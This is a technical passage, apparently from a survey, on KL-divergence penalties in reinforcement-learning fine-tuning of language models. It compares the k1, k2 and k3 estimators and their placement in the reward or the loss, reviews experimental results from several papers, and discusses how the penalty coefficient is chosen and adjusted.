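Both the forward and the reverse KL are zero only when the policy equals the reference, so k3 in the loss still pulls the policy towards the reference. The two KLs give different results once a reward favours moving away from the reference, because training then settles where the gradient of the expected reward equals β times the gradient of the KL. In the two-token example, with the earlier rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to s is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of A. The gradient of the forward KL is p − 0.5, so with k3 in the loss, training settles where p(1 − p) = β·(p − 0.5).

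| β | Probability of A, correct gradient | Probability of A, k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.707 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.809 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.952 |

The two optima agree to three decimal places when the penalty is strong, but when it is weak, k3 in the loss leaves far more probability on the worse token. At β = 0.1 it leaves about 5%, compared with 0.005% under the correct gradient. Rescaling β would not make the columns match in general, because the solutions have different functional forms. The correct gradient leads to π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, where r is the reward, and k3 in the loss leads to the forward-KL solution from an earlier section, β·π_ref/(Λ − r).

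Tang and Munos tested these predictions on a policy that chooses among 100 options, few enough to calculate every gradient exactly. They drew the reference's logits from a standard normal distribution and added more normal noise to get the policy's starting logits. By default they used four samples per gradient estimate, and they repeated each experiment 100 times.

The first experiment measured the error of the gradient estimates. With the correct gradient, the error kept falling as more samples were drawn. With k1 or k3 in the loss, it levelled off, as expected from a biased estimate. The policy was then trained to minimise the KL alone. The correct gradient reduced the KL as expected, and k3 in the loss reduced it more slowly. With k1 in the loss, the KL rose, probably because updates that average to zero make the weights drift at random.

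The last test added random rewards, started the policy at the reference, and tracked its divergence from π*, the optimum of the usual objective. The correct gradient brought the policy closer to π*, and closer still with 16 or 64 samples per estimate. With k3 in the loss, the distance from π* stopped shrinking regardless of the number of samples, while the distance from the forward-KL optimum kept shrinking. The k3 loss was therefore solving a different problem, and extra samples only brought the policy closer to that problem's solution.

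### Whole responses and single tokens

A response has many tokens, and an early token affects which tokens come later. Write ℓ_t for the log-ratio of the token at position t. Treating the response as a single choice, the gradient of the sequence KL is the average of

(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T) · (∇log π_θ(y₁|x) + … + ∇log π_θ(y_T|x, y_<T))

Multiplying this out gives one product for each pair of positions. Wherever the log-ratio comes from an earlier position than the gradient, the product averages zero, because the earlier log-ratio is already fixed when the policy picks the later token, and ∇log π_θ averages zero over that pick. What remains is

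∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = E[ Σ_t (ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T) · ∇log π_θ(y_t|x, y_<t) ]

Each token's weight is its own log-ratio plus those of all later tokens. A loss that adds up separate penalties for each token, with the correct gradient at each position, gives only

E[ Σ_t ℓ_t · ∇log π_θ(y_t|x, y_<t) ]

This version leaves out a token's effect on later divergence. That effect matters in the earlier example of two-token responses, where the reference always assigns (0.5, 0.5). The policy assigns (0.8, 0.2) at the first token and (0.95, 0.05) after a B, and it matches the reference after an A. It has one logit for the first token and one for the token after a B.

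| Penalty | Gradient for the first token's logit | Gradient for the logit after a B |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence reverse KL, full gradient | 0.143 | 0.028 |
| k2 per token, in the loss | 0.222 | 0.028 |
| k3 per token, in the loss | 0.300 | 0.090 |
| Sequence forward KL, full gradient | 0.300 | 0.225 |

Starting with A avoids the 0.495 nats of divergence that follow a B, so the full gradient opposes A less than the token-level loss does. If the same divergence followed an A instead, the full gradient would be 0.301, but the token-level loss would still give 0.222. The token-level loss can therefore be too strong or too weak, depending on how much divergence follows each token.

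The k3 row matches neither full gradient. At each position, k3 in the loss gives the gradient of a forward KL, but the preceding tokens come from the policy. A sequence-level forward KL averages over text from the reference instead. The policy starts with B 20% of the time and the reference 50%, so the result for the logit after a B is 0.090 instead of 0.225. Tang and Munos conclude that token-level k3 does not give even part of the gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence.

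Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward is equivalent to k2 in the loss by treating the whole response as one action, so their k2 is half the square of the summed log-ratio, ½(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T)². That version does give 0.143 for the first logit, but a program that squares each token's log-ratio and then adds the results gets 0.222.

Values of β are therefore hard to compare between the two placements. In a 1,000-token response that diverges by 0.002 nats per token, the first token's weight averages about 2 in the full gradient and 0.002 in the token-level one. This does not make the token-level penalty 1,000 times weaker, because any part of the weight that is the same for every choice of first token has no effect on the average gradient. The difference in strength depends on how much the choice of token changes the later divergence, which varies by position.

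Normalisation also affects the penalty differently in the two placements. As Liu and colleagues describe, PPO-style programs subtract the penalty from the reward and then normalise the result, which scales both by the same factor. GRPO normalises only the reward. If the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.25, GRPO multiplies their differences by four but leaves the KL term unchanged, so the same β has a quarter of the influence, relative to the raw reward, that it would have without normalisation.

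The full gradient is noisier because each weight is a sum of many log-ratios. Tang and Munos describe two ways to reduce the noise without adding bias. The first drops the products that average to zero, which are almost half of them. The second keeps the whole sum and subtracts the average summed log-ratio of the other responses to the same prompt.

Zhang and Ba advise against the full gradient for reasoning models because these models have long responses and reliable rewards, and the full gradient penalises each token for all later divergence. They concede that it may look more correct for the stated objective, but say it does not help in this setting. This is a practical argument for a different penalty and does not change the mathematics above.

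### The missing importance weight

When GRPO takes several update steps on one batch, the tokens come from π_old. An importance weight corrects the reward term for this, but the KL term has none. Zhang and colleagues identify this as an error in GRPO and multiply k3 by the weight:

w · (r − 1 − log r), with w = π_θ/π_old and r = π_ref/π_θ

The training of *DeepSeek-V3.2* used the same correction. The weight fixes more than the source of the tokens, because it also depends on θ. Differentiating the product gives

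∇(w·k3) = w·k3·∇log π_θ + w·(1 − r)·∇log π_θ = w·log(π_θ/π_ref)·∇log π_θ

The term with k3 is the sampling part, which the loss otherwise lacks. When it joins the estimate part, the r cancels and only the log-ratio remains. This happens only if the program differentiates the weight. If the program treats w as a fixed number, the result is still the gradient of the forward KL. Suppose π_old and π_ref are both (0.5, 0.5) and π_θ has reached (0.8, 0.2):

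| Loss term, with tokens from π_old | Gradient |
|---|---|
| k3 without a weight, as in GRPO | 0.638 |
| k3 with the weight as a fixed number | 0.300 |
| k3 with the weight differentiated | 0.222 |

The weight is useful even in on-policy training, where its value is exactly 1. Zhang and Ba's K3++ estimator multiplies k3 by this weight, written as π_θ divided by a frozen copy of itself. The weight leaves the value unchanged, but its derivative supplies the sampling part of the gradient. Their K4 applies the same weight to a frozen k1 and also has the correct value and gradient at each token.

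DeepSeek's report puts most emphasis on tokens that the policy has nearly stopped producing. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.5 under both π_old and π_ref, and the updates have since reduced it to 0.001. The unweighted k3 gives it a coefficient of 1 − 500 = −499. With the weight, the coefficient is 0.002 × (−6.2) = −0.012, about 40,000 times smaller. According to the report, the unweighted version produces noisy updates that add up, lower the quality of later samples, and destabilise training. The correction has a drawback for anyone who wants to preserve variety, because the large coefficient also pushed the token's probability strongly back up. The corrected gradient pushes only weakly because it matches the reverse KL, which hardly penalises such drops in probability.

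DeepSeek's report calls the corrected gradient unbiased. This is true for each token given the text before it, because the gradient's average over tokens from π_old is the gradient of the KL between the two next-token distributions. For whole responses it is still biased, because the preceding text comes from π_old and the loss ignores each token's effect on later ones. In the example with two-token responses, suppose π_old matches the reference everywhere. The weighted k3 then gives 0.070 for the logit after a B, when the true value is 0.028, because B comes first in half of the old responses and only a fifth of the new ones. For the first token's logit, it gives 0.222 instead of 0.143. As Shah and colleagues note, an unbiased gradient for whole responses requires the whole-response importance weight, which has high variance.

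PPO multiplies the entire advantage by w, so a penalty in the reward is importance-weighted automatically. The penalty can still be out of date if a program computes the log-ratios only once, when it generates the batch, because they then compare π_old with π_ref. In the example above those two models are identical, so the penalty is zero throughout the batch, even after the policy has moved to (0.8, 0.2). Liu and colleagues recommend recomputing the coefficient with the current policy on every pass through the batch.

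They also propose a version with separate clipping for the reward and the KL term, but the formula appears to contain a sign error. It subtracts the minimum of the clipped and unclipped KL terms, whereas PPO's rule applied to a penalty would require the maximum. As printed, a token that is already too likely stops being penalised once its probability has risen past the clipping limit. Their other version, which subtracts the penalty from the reward before clipping, does not have this problem.

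### Bug or design

Tang and Munos call k3 in the loss "a *bug* rather than a design" because the stated objective contains KL(π_θ‖π_ref), but the code follows the gradient of a different quantity. The penalty still provides some restraint, which they regard as incidental.

They contrast their position with that of Zhang and colleagues, who treat the direction of the KL as a design choice and give k3 an interpretation of its own, as an unnormalised KL. This is a version of the divergence for quantities that need not add up to 1:

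UKL(P‖Q) = Σ P·log(P/Q) + Σ (Q − P)

The average of k3 is exactly this expression, so r − 1 becomes part of the definition. For two proper probability distributions, the extra sum and its gradient are both zero, so the full gradient of UKL(π_θ‖π_ref) in the two-token example is 0.222, the same as for the ordinary reverse KL. The interpretation explains the form of k3 but does not justify the gradient of 0.300 that results from differentiating k3 in the loss. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it does, and they say that GRPO's gradient does not generally match the intended objective.

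In their framework, a term shaped like k3 does belong in the loss when the responses come from the reference itself. The average of w − 1 − log w, with w = π_θ/π_ref, is then the forward KL. Because the reference is fixed, changing θ does not change which responses appear in the batch, so differentiating the estimate gives the full gradient. This penalty is forward by design, and it differs from GRPO's term in both the ratio and the source of the responses.

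Liu and colleagues trace the confusion to how people choose estimators. The argument for k3 in GRPO cites Schulman's post and the fact that k3 is an unbiased estimate of the KL's value. They argue that a loss should be judged by its gradient instead. Their clearest counterexample is k1 in the loss, which is also an unbiased estimate of the KL but has no regularising effect. They therefore recommend k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss, and describe k3 in the loss as a biased approximation that may still suit someone who wants a milder constraint late in training.

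The three papers largely agree on the mathematics. "Bug" seems the right word for k3 in the loss when the implementation is meant to penalise the reverse KL. Someone could still choose it deliberately, for its stronger pull towards tokens whose probability the policy has greatly reduced, but they would have to justify it by how well it trains models, because for whole responses no known divergence has that gradient.

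## What training runs show about estimator and placement

The penalties in the previous section have different gradients, but only training runs can show how much the difference matters for a language model. In the most direct test, Shah and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems with checkable answers. Each run used k1 or k3, in the reward or in the loss, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They trained on-policy with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the critic-free method that Ahmadian and colleagues used, and sampled five responses per problem.

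### Four configurations on the same problems

| Configuration | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at β = 1, possibly at 0.1 | Unstable except at β = 0.1 |
| k3 in the reward | Full or partial collapse at every β | Full or partial collapse at every β |

The paper lists the Qwen run with k1 in the loss at β = 0.1 as both stable and unstable. In the stable runs with k1 in the loss, Qwen performed about as well as it did without a penalty. Theory predicts this result because the term's gradient averages zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise from the term caused the instability in the other runs.

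They then compared the two stable configurations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward had the following average relative gains over k3 in the loss.

| Model | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

A relative gain of 19.06% would raise an accuracy of 40% to 47.6%, not to 59%. Qwen gained more outside the training domain, the benefit the paper emphasises, but Llama showed the opposite pattern. The scores average 32 answers per question over three evaluation seeds, but each configuration appears to have had only one training run per model. The result therefore rests on two models and one training dataset, with no measure of how much it would vary between training runs.

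Comparing the configurations at the same β is also not entirely fair, because the same coefficient can restrain the policy more in one than in the other. Both did better as β fell, and 0.05 was the lowest value tested, so k3 in the loss might match the other configuration at a smaller β.

Shah and colleagues examined whether the policy's entropy or its forward KL from the base model could explain the gap in accuracy. Entropy was lower with k1 in the reward, and forward KL was lower with k3 in the loss, but they concluded that neither measurement directly explains the gap. Lower entropy could have helped accuracy a little, because it makes unlikely tokens less common when sampling at temperature 1. This is unclear, though, because the listed evaluation settings include a min-p of 1, which taken literally would keep only the most likely token at each step.

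Another experiment put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient. After 150 steps with Qwen at β = 0.1, three configurations beat k3 in the loss alone: k1 in the reward, k1 in both places, and k3 in both places. Of these, k1 in the reward did best on mathematics, and k3 in both places did best on the science questions. This experiment is better evidence than the main comparison that the gradient matters, because adding the missing part of the gradient to k3 improved the results without changing the estimator. But the results come from one model at one β, and the added part may also change the strength of the penalty.

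The team also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, to predict a program's outputs from its inputs or its inputs from its outputs. At β = 0.1, k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward again tended to hurt performance. The best run had no KL penalty, so a correct gradient doesn't guarantee that the penalty is useful.

### Training on older responses

Shah and colleagues also trained the same 4-billion-parameter model asynchronously, with responses that came from an older version of the policy. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver makes a target number from a few given numbers. They tested asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, which are roughly the number of updates by which the generating model could lag behind. β was only 0.005. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but became unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward, or no penalty.

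Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, with k1 in the reward scoring higher than k3 in the loss on every evaluation. All four configurations have biased gradients for the sequence KL when the responses are old, so k1 in the reward cannot have scored higher because its gradient was unbiased.

Old responses also turn k1 in the loss from ineffective to harmful. Minimising log π_θ on responses from π_old increases KL(π_old‖π_θ), so the term pushes the policy away from the model that generated the batch. If π_old is (0.5, 0.5) and π_θ is (0.8, 0.2), the gradient of k1 in the loss averages −0.3, which moves the policy further towards token A. This may be why Shah and colleagues saw worse instability when they merely split each batch of 1,024 into four updates. With k1 in the reward, the same split caused no trouble.

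### Equal β or equal KL

Tang and Munos found much less difference between k3 in the loss and the correct gradient. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 instruction model on the same 7,500 MATH problems and plotted its training reward against its KL from the reference. The model earned the least reward for a given KL with k1 in the loss, so a working penalty did help. But k3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves, for example at β = 0.001. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the forward and reverse KL were nearly the same.

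The results diverged when the two models started far apart. In this experiment, an 8-billion-parameter student learned from a 70-billion-parameter teacher by minimising the KL between them on the student's own responses. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress. The full gradient for whole responses reduced it faster still, especially with either of the two noise-reduction methods from the previous section. The experiment measured only reverse KL, which k3 in the loss does not target, so it does not show that the k3 student gave worse answers. It used one pair of models and one set of prompts, and the paper does not report the number of training seeds.

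The two papers do not contradict each other, but the distinction between low and high KL doesn't fully explain why their results differ. Shah and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same problems with a β at least 50 times larger. Unless the two programs scale the penalty very differently, the larger β should have kept their policy even closer to the reference, where the direction of the KL matters even less. Yet they found a gap of almost 16% on mathematics.

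A more likely explanation is that Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal KL, while Shah and colleagues compared accuracy at equal β. At the same β, two penalties can leave the policy at different points on the same curve of reward against KL. The forward KL measurements fit this explanation, since k3 in the loss kept Qwen closer to the base model and weaker penalties generally gave better scores. They are not conclusive, because k3 in the loss targets forward KL and could lower it without changing reverse KL. Plotting accuracy against reverse KL for both configurations would show whether k1 in the reward is better or just less restrictive.

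The configurations also differ in which log-ratios enter each token's update, and neither experiment isolates this effect. With k1 in the reward, each token's update includes the log-ratios of later tokens, while k3 in the loss uses only the token's own. Using k2 in the loss would have helped separate this effect from the effect of the KL's direction, because k2 gives the correct reverse-KL gradient at each token without the later log-ratios. Shah and colleagues left k2 out because they limited their study to unbiased estimators in common use.

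### k2 and k3 in the loss

Liu and colleagues compared k1, k2 and k3 in the loss, using GRPO on about 7,300 mathematics prompts. They trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models on-policy, with eight responses per prompt. They report a β of 0.5, which is 500 times DeepSeek-R1's. The table gives the models' average benchmark scores in per cent.

| | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, general | 7B, maths | 7B, general |
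|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No KL | 31.3 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 in the loss | 30.9 | 25.3 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 in the loss | 24.0 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 in the loss | 24.1 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |

The smaller model trained almost identically with k1 in the loss and with no penalty. The larger model did too at first, but the run with k1 in the loss later moved suddenly away from the reference. Its final scores were still similar, so k1 in the loss did less damage here than in most of the Llama runs by Shah and colleagues.

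With the same coefficient β, k2 held both models closer to the reference than k3 did and made the reward less variable, so Liu and colleagues prefer k2. But k3 scored slightly higher in all four columns, and both penalties lowered accuracy by far more than the difference between them. Even the weaker penalty was too strong at this β for good performance. The experiment covered two related models and one kind of task, and it did not include k1 in the reward. It does not show whether k2 or k3 would produce the better model at a useful strength.

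The general benchmarks may also be poor measures of reasoning. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.2% on ARC-c, a set of mostly four-option science questions on which guessing would give about 25%. After training without a penalty, it scored 81.7%. Much of that increase probably came from learning to give answers in the expected format, since the reward included a format check. A strong penalty can prevent the model from learning even the format, and the scores with k2 and k3 were only 31.3% and 29.6%.

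### When a penalty in the reward fails

Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models (1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters) on about 12,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO with five responses per problem. When they subtracted each response's summed log-ratio from its reward before GRPO's normalisation, all three models collapsed. This result seems at first to contradict the advice to put k1 in the reward.

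The likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose all five responses are correct and their summed log-ratios are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 nats. With β = 0.01, the penalised rewards run from 0.98 down to 0.94. RLOO turns these into advantages between 0.025 and −0.025. GRPO divides by a standard deviation of 0.014, so its advantages run from 1.41 to −1.41. With β = 0.0001, GRPO's advantages would be practically the same. When the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, only the penalty distinguishes them, and under GRPO β has almost no effect on its strength.

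Liu and colleagues warn about this kind of amplification in general and propose a minimum value for the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues give a more theoretical reason. For rewards of 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximise 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p, and adding the KL to the reward distorts that objective. They also object that every token in a response receives the same share of the penalty, but that alone is unlikely to cause a collapse, because it is equally true of the stable RLOO runs. The asynchronous runs by Shah and colleagues also point to the division as the cause, since they used Dr. GRPO, which omits it. But no experiment here changed only the normalisation, and the models and response lengths also differed.

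Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the penalty after normalisation. Their method, Future-KL Regularized Policy Optimization (FRPO), subtracts from each token's advantage β times the sum of the log-ratios for that token and all later tokens. This gives the same average KL gradient as k1 in the reward. Comparing FRPO with a KL penalty in the loss therefore nearly replicates the main comparison by Shah and colleagues. The next table shows average pass@16 scores on six mathematics benchmarks, where pass@16 is the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

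| Qwen3 base model | No KL | KL in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| 4B | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| 30B | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

FRPO did clearly better on the largest model and slightly better on the smallest. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty in the loss did better, and it led on all six benchmarks when measured by average accuracy instead of pass@16. The correct gradient therefore has no consistent advantage across these models. The reported standard deviations come from resampling the answers, so they do not include differences between training runs.

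### Estimators and directions inside one method

Yao and colleagues also varied the estimator and the direction of the KL within FRPO, but only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They chose k1 because k3 is never negative, so its sum always penalises a token, even one that helped keep the response close to the reference. k1 also did better in their training curves, with the larger gap for forward KL. But on the final benchmarks, reverse k3 averaged 52.4%, compared with 52.2% for the standard version with k1.

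This k3 variant inserts the estimate into the advantage as a fixed number, much like k3 in the reward, yet training did not collapse. The coefficient was 0.01, a fifth of the lowest value in the on-policy runs by Shah and colleagues, so their finding that k3 in the reward leads to collapse may depend on the strength of the penalty. The incorrect gradient is still a good reason to avoid k3 in the reward.

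Forward k3 averaged 47.8%, compared with 52.4% for reverse k3, which supports the choice of reverse KL in this setting. Subtracting a rough baseline from reverse k3 reduced its average to 47.9% but raised its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 11.8% to 19.9%. With so few problems and apparently one run per variant, small differences on a single benchmark are weak evidence.

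Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with forward and reverse KL penalties, each in two forms of the loss, and found that neither direction was consistently better. The table shows the best average accuracy during training, in per cent.

| Form of the loss | Direction | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully differentiated | Forward | 61.8 | 48.7 |
| Fully differentiated | Reverse | 52.6 | 49.4 |
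| Weight held fixed | Forward | 59.6 | 50.3 |
| Weight held fixed | Reverse | 57.8 | 52.1 |

In both forms, forward KL did better on the 2024 problems and reverse KL did better on the 2025 problems. The two forms have the same gradient before clipping, but their reverse-KL scores on the 2024 problems differ by about five points. Clipping and chance can evidently matter as much as many of the effects these papers attribute to the estimator. The reference was a recent version of the policy, so the results may not apply to a penalty against the initial model.

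### A diffusion language model

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* reports the sharpest difference between estimators. Diffusion language models fill in masked text over several steps, in no fixed order, so they do not provide the left-to-right token probabilities that the usual estimators need. The paper instead approximates the log-probability of the whole response by a lower bound and uses that to calculate the KL penalty in the loss. On Sudoku, training with k2 was stable and reached the highest reward. With k1, the reward rose at first, then fluctuated widely and fell to zero. With k3, it stayed low throughout.

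The paper attributes the failure to the exponential in k3, which is a serious problem when k3 is computed over whole responses. If the reference gives each token in a 256-token response a log-probability 0.05 higher than the policy does, the whole-response difference is 12.8, which makes k3 about 362,000 and k2 about 82. If k3 is instead computed for each token and then summed, the total is only 0.33. The failure is therefore weak evidence about GRPO's usual token-level k3. The evidence also comes from only one task, and one version of the paper misprints the k3 formula, so it is somewhat unclear what that run tested.

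### Learned reward models

None of these comparisons used a reward model trained on human preferences. The rewards came from automatic checks, except in the distillation experiment, which had no reward. Amini and colleagues did not use k3 or change the placement in their RLHF runs.

The ranking may not carry over to RLHF. A reward model gives continuous scores, so exact ties within a group are rare, and a penalty in the reward might cause fewer problems under GRPO. But Liu and colleagues point out that these scores can cluster on very easy or very hard prompts, and then dividing by the group's standard deviation would still amplify small differences. A policy that learns to exploit a reward model may also move much further from the reference than the policies in most of these mathematics runs. The distillation experiment suggests that k3 in the loss and the correct gradient are most likely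 to give different results when the policy is far from the reference.

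## Setting the strength of the penalty

The experiments in the previous section used coefficients from 0.001 to 1, and published training recipes use coefficients from zero to about 0.4. These values are hard to interpret on their own because reward units differ between papers.

### How reward scaling changes the effective coefficient

The optimal policy depends on r and β only through r/β, so multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. In the two-token example with β = 1, either change raises the optimal probability of token A from 0.731 to 0.99995. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, because it multiplies every response's weight and Z by the same factor.

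GRPO complicates the choice of β because it normalises the reward but not the KL term. Suppose correct answers earn 1, incorrect answers earn 0, and half of the group is correct. The standard deviation is then 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the scale of the reward, which halves the effective β.

Some methods subtract the penalty from the reward before normalising, which leaves the ratio between the two unchanged. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of open reasoning models, describes the REINFORCE++ algorithm this way.

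| Method | Effective β at a standard deviation of 0.5 | Effect of multiplying all rewards by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No division | β | Divides effective β by 10 |
| Divide the reward, KL in the loss | β/2 | None |
| Subtract the penalty, then divide | β | Divides effective β by 10 |

In the middle row, the effective coefficient for each prompt is β times the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. If only one response in 16 is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the penalty has about a quarter of its nominal strength. The penalty is also relatively weak on prompts that the policy almost always gets right, but if all 16 responses are correct, the normalised rewards are all zero and only the KL term is left.

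Normalisation also moves the optimum. In the two-token example with k3 in the loss and β = 0.5, training without normalisation settles where token A's probability, p, is 0.809. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) in a large group, moves p to 0.947.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the group's mean reward but, unlike *DeepSeek-R1*, does not divide by the standard deviation. For a prompt with half of the answers correct, DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001 is therefore equivalent to 0.0005 in DeepSeek-V3.2. If a learned reward model gives a group scores with a standard deviation of 2, dividing by it instead doubles the effective β.

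### Published coefficients

Three well-documented PPO recipes put the penalty in the reward. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used 0.001. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 0.05 to train a 13-billion-parameter model, or 0.0325 when the reward model had 70 billion parameters.

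GRPO recipes put the penalty in the loss. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used a coefficient of 0.04, and DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001. *Euston* (2026), a recipe for training an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether mathematical statements are true, also used 0.001.

| Recipe | β | Reward | Placement | KL over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.02 | Log-odds score, shifted by a constant | Reward | Sum |
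| Anthropic's assistant | 0.001 | Log-odds score | Reward | Sum |
| Ivison and colleagues | 0.05 or 0.0325 | Log-odds score | Reward | Sum |
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | Reward-model score, divided by group standard deviation | Loss | Mean per response |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | Mostly rule-based, divided by group standard deviation | Loss | Whole response, as printed |
| *Euston* | 0.001 | 1 or 0, divided by group standard deviation | Loss | Set in verl |

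The formula in the DeepSeek-R1 paper applies k3 to the probability of the whole response, whereas GRPO normally applies it to each token. The formula may be shorthand, since k3 can become extremely large when applied to a whole response of thousands of tokens.

The three PPO recipes all measure reward in log-odds of preference, so β can be translated into preference rates. Suppose one response has a log-ratio 10 nats higher than another. With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, it needs 0.2 more reward to offset its larger penalty, which means that people would have to prefer it 55% of the time. The figure is 62% with Ivison and colleagues' coefficient of 0.05, and 50.2% with Anthropic's 0.001. Anthropic's KL was typically below 100 nats, so the whole penalty was below 0.1. Anthropic comments that such a small penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

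In GRPO, the unit of reward is one group standard deviation. Ignoring the difference in gradients between the two placements of the penalty, a response whose reward is two standard deviations higher than another's can offset 50 extra nats of KL in DeepSeekMath and 2,000 in DeepSeek-R1. Response length may explain part of this gap. DeepSeekMath limited responses to 1,024 tokens and DeepSeek-R1 to 32,768, so at the same KL per token, the longest responses in DeepSeek-R1 would have 32 times the summed KL.

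The same coefficient can set penalties of different strengths. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) trained a theorem prover using GRPO with a coefficient of 0.02, the same as InstructGPT's. Each nat of divergence carries a penalty of 0.02 standard deviations of a group's rewards for the theorem prover, but 0.02 units of log-odds for InstructGPT. At the low end, *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) used a coefficient of 0.0001 to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH.

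### Finding a good value

Most teams choose a fixed β by trying several values. For InstructGPT, values of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best. A much stronger penalty worked poorly as a replacement for the extra training on pretraining text that the team used to limit forgetting. With the original GPT-3 as the reference, a small model still lost performance on public benchmarks at β = 2.0, a hundred times the default, and its reward fell sharply.

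Ivison and colleagues tried β values of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, average performance dropped substantially as β fell. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it dropped less and peaked at a lower β. They attribute this to larger reward models being harder to exploit, which fits earlier research. But they did not normalise the rewards, so any difference in the spread of the two models' scores would by itself have shifted the best β.

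The best β also depended on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses, the lowest β gave the highest score. The reward models had also learned from GPT-4's preferences, so following them more closely raised the score. That β reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics, so a team that tuned β on AlpacaEval 2 alone would choose a penalty too weak for general use.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also found no simple trend in its GRPO runs. A β of 0.04 made the model significantly worse, although DeepSeekMath had used the same value successfully. Lowering β below a certain point did not improve accuracy further, while the gradients became larger and the updates less stable. The paper suggests a larger β when groups are small, because their advantage estimates are noisier.

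### Adjusting the coefficient towards a target

A fixed coefficient does not fix how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β after each step:

e = clip( (KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

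The error e is relative to the target, and clipping limits it to 20% in either direction. Suppose the target is 8 nats, as in one of their experiments, and β is 0.1. If the measured KL is 8.8 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%, to 0.101. If the KL is 16 nats, the error is 1, but clipping reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, to 0.102. At that maximum rate, β takes 35 steps to double. Their runs on the style tasks had nearly 2,000 batches, so the controller could still change β by several orders of magnitude.

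A KL target has the advantage of not depending on the scale of the reward. In the two-token example, a target of 0.193 nats corresponds to β = 0.72. If every reward were 10 times as large, β would have to be 7.2 to meet the same target. However, a target does depend on how the program adds up the KL and on the length of the responses. Ziegler's 8 nats were spread over 24 tokens, or 0.33 per token.

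The 2017 PPO paper used a coarser rule for its own penalty, doubling β when the measured KL was more than 1.5 times the target and halving it when the KL was below the target divided by 1.5. When the measured KL is twice the target, this rule doubles β, while Ziegler's raises it by 2%.

More importantly, the PPO rule targets KL(π_old‖π_θ), the distance from the policy that generated the batch. In the earlier example of ten steps from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), each step is about 0.002 nats. With a target of 0.002 nats, the PPO rule would never change β, even though the total distance reaches 0.223 nats. Ziegler's rule limits the total because it responds to the distance from the initial policy. A paper that mentions an "adaptive KL penalty" has to specify which of the two distances the penalty controls.

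A paper that adapts β during training has to report more than the initial coefficient, which may have little to do with the value at the end of training. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, which implements Ziegler's rule, takes an initial coefficient, a target, and a horizon that sets how quickly β changes.

The controller can adjust β too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) ran PPO with an adaptive penalty that started at 0.05. Partway through, the reward began to fall, which the paper attributes to the policy moving so far that the KL term dominated. A slow controller makes this more likely, because β can keep rising for many steps while the KL is above its target. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward but a much larger KL.

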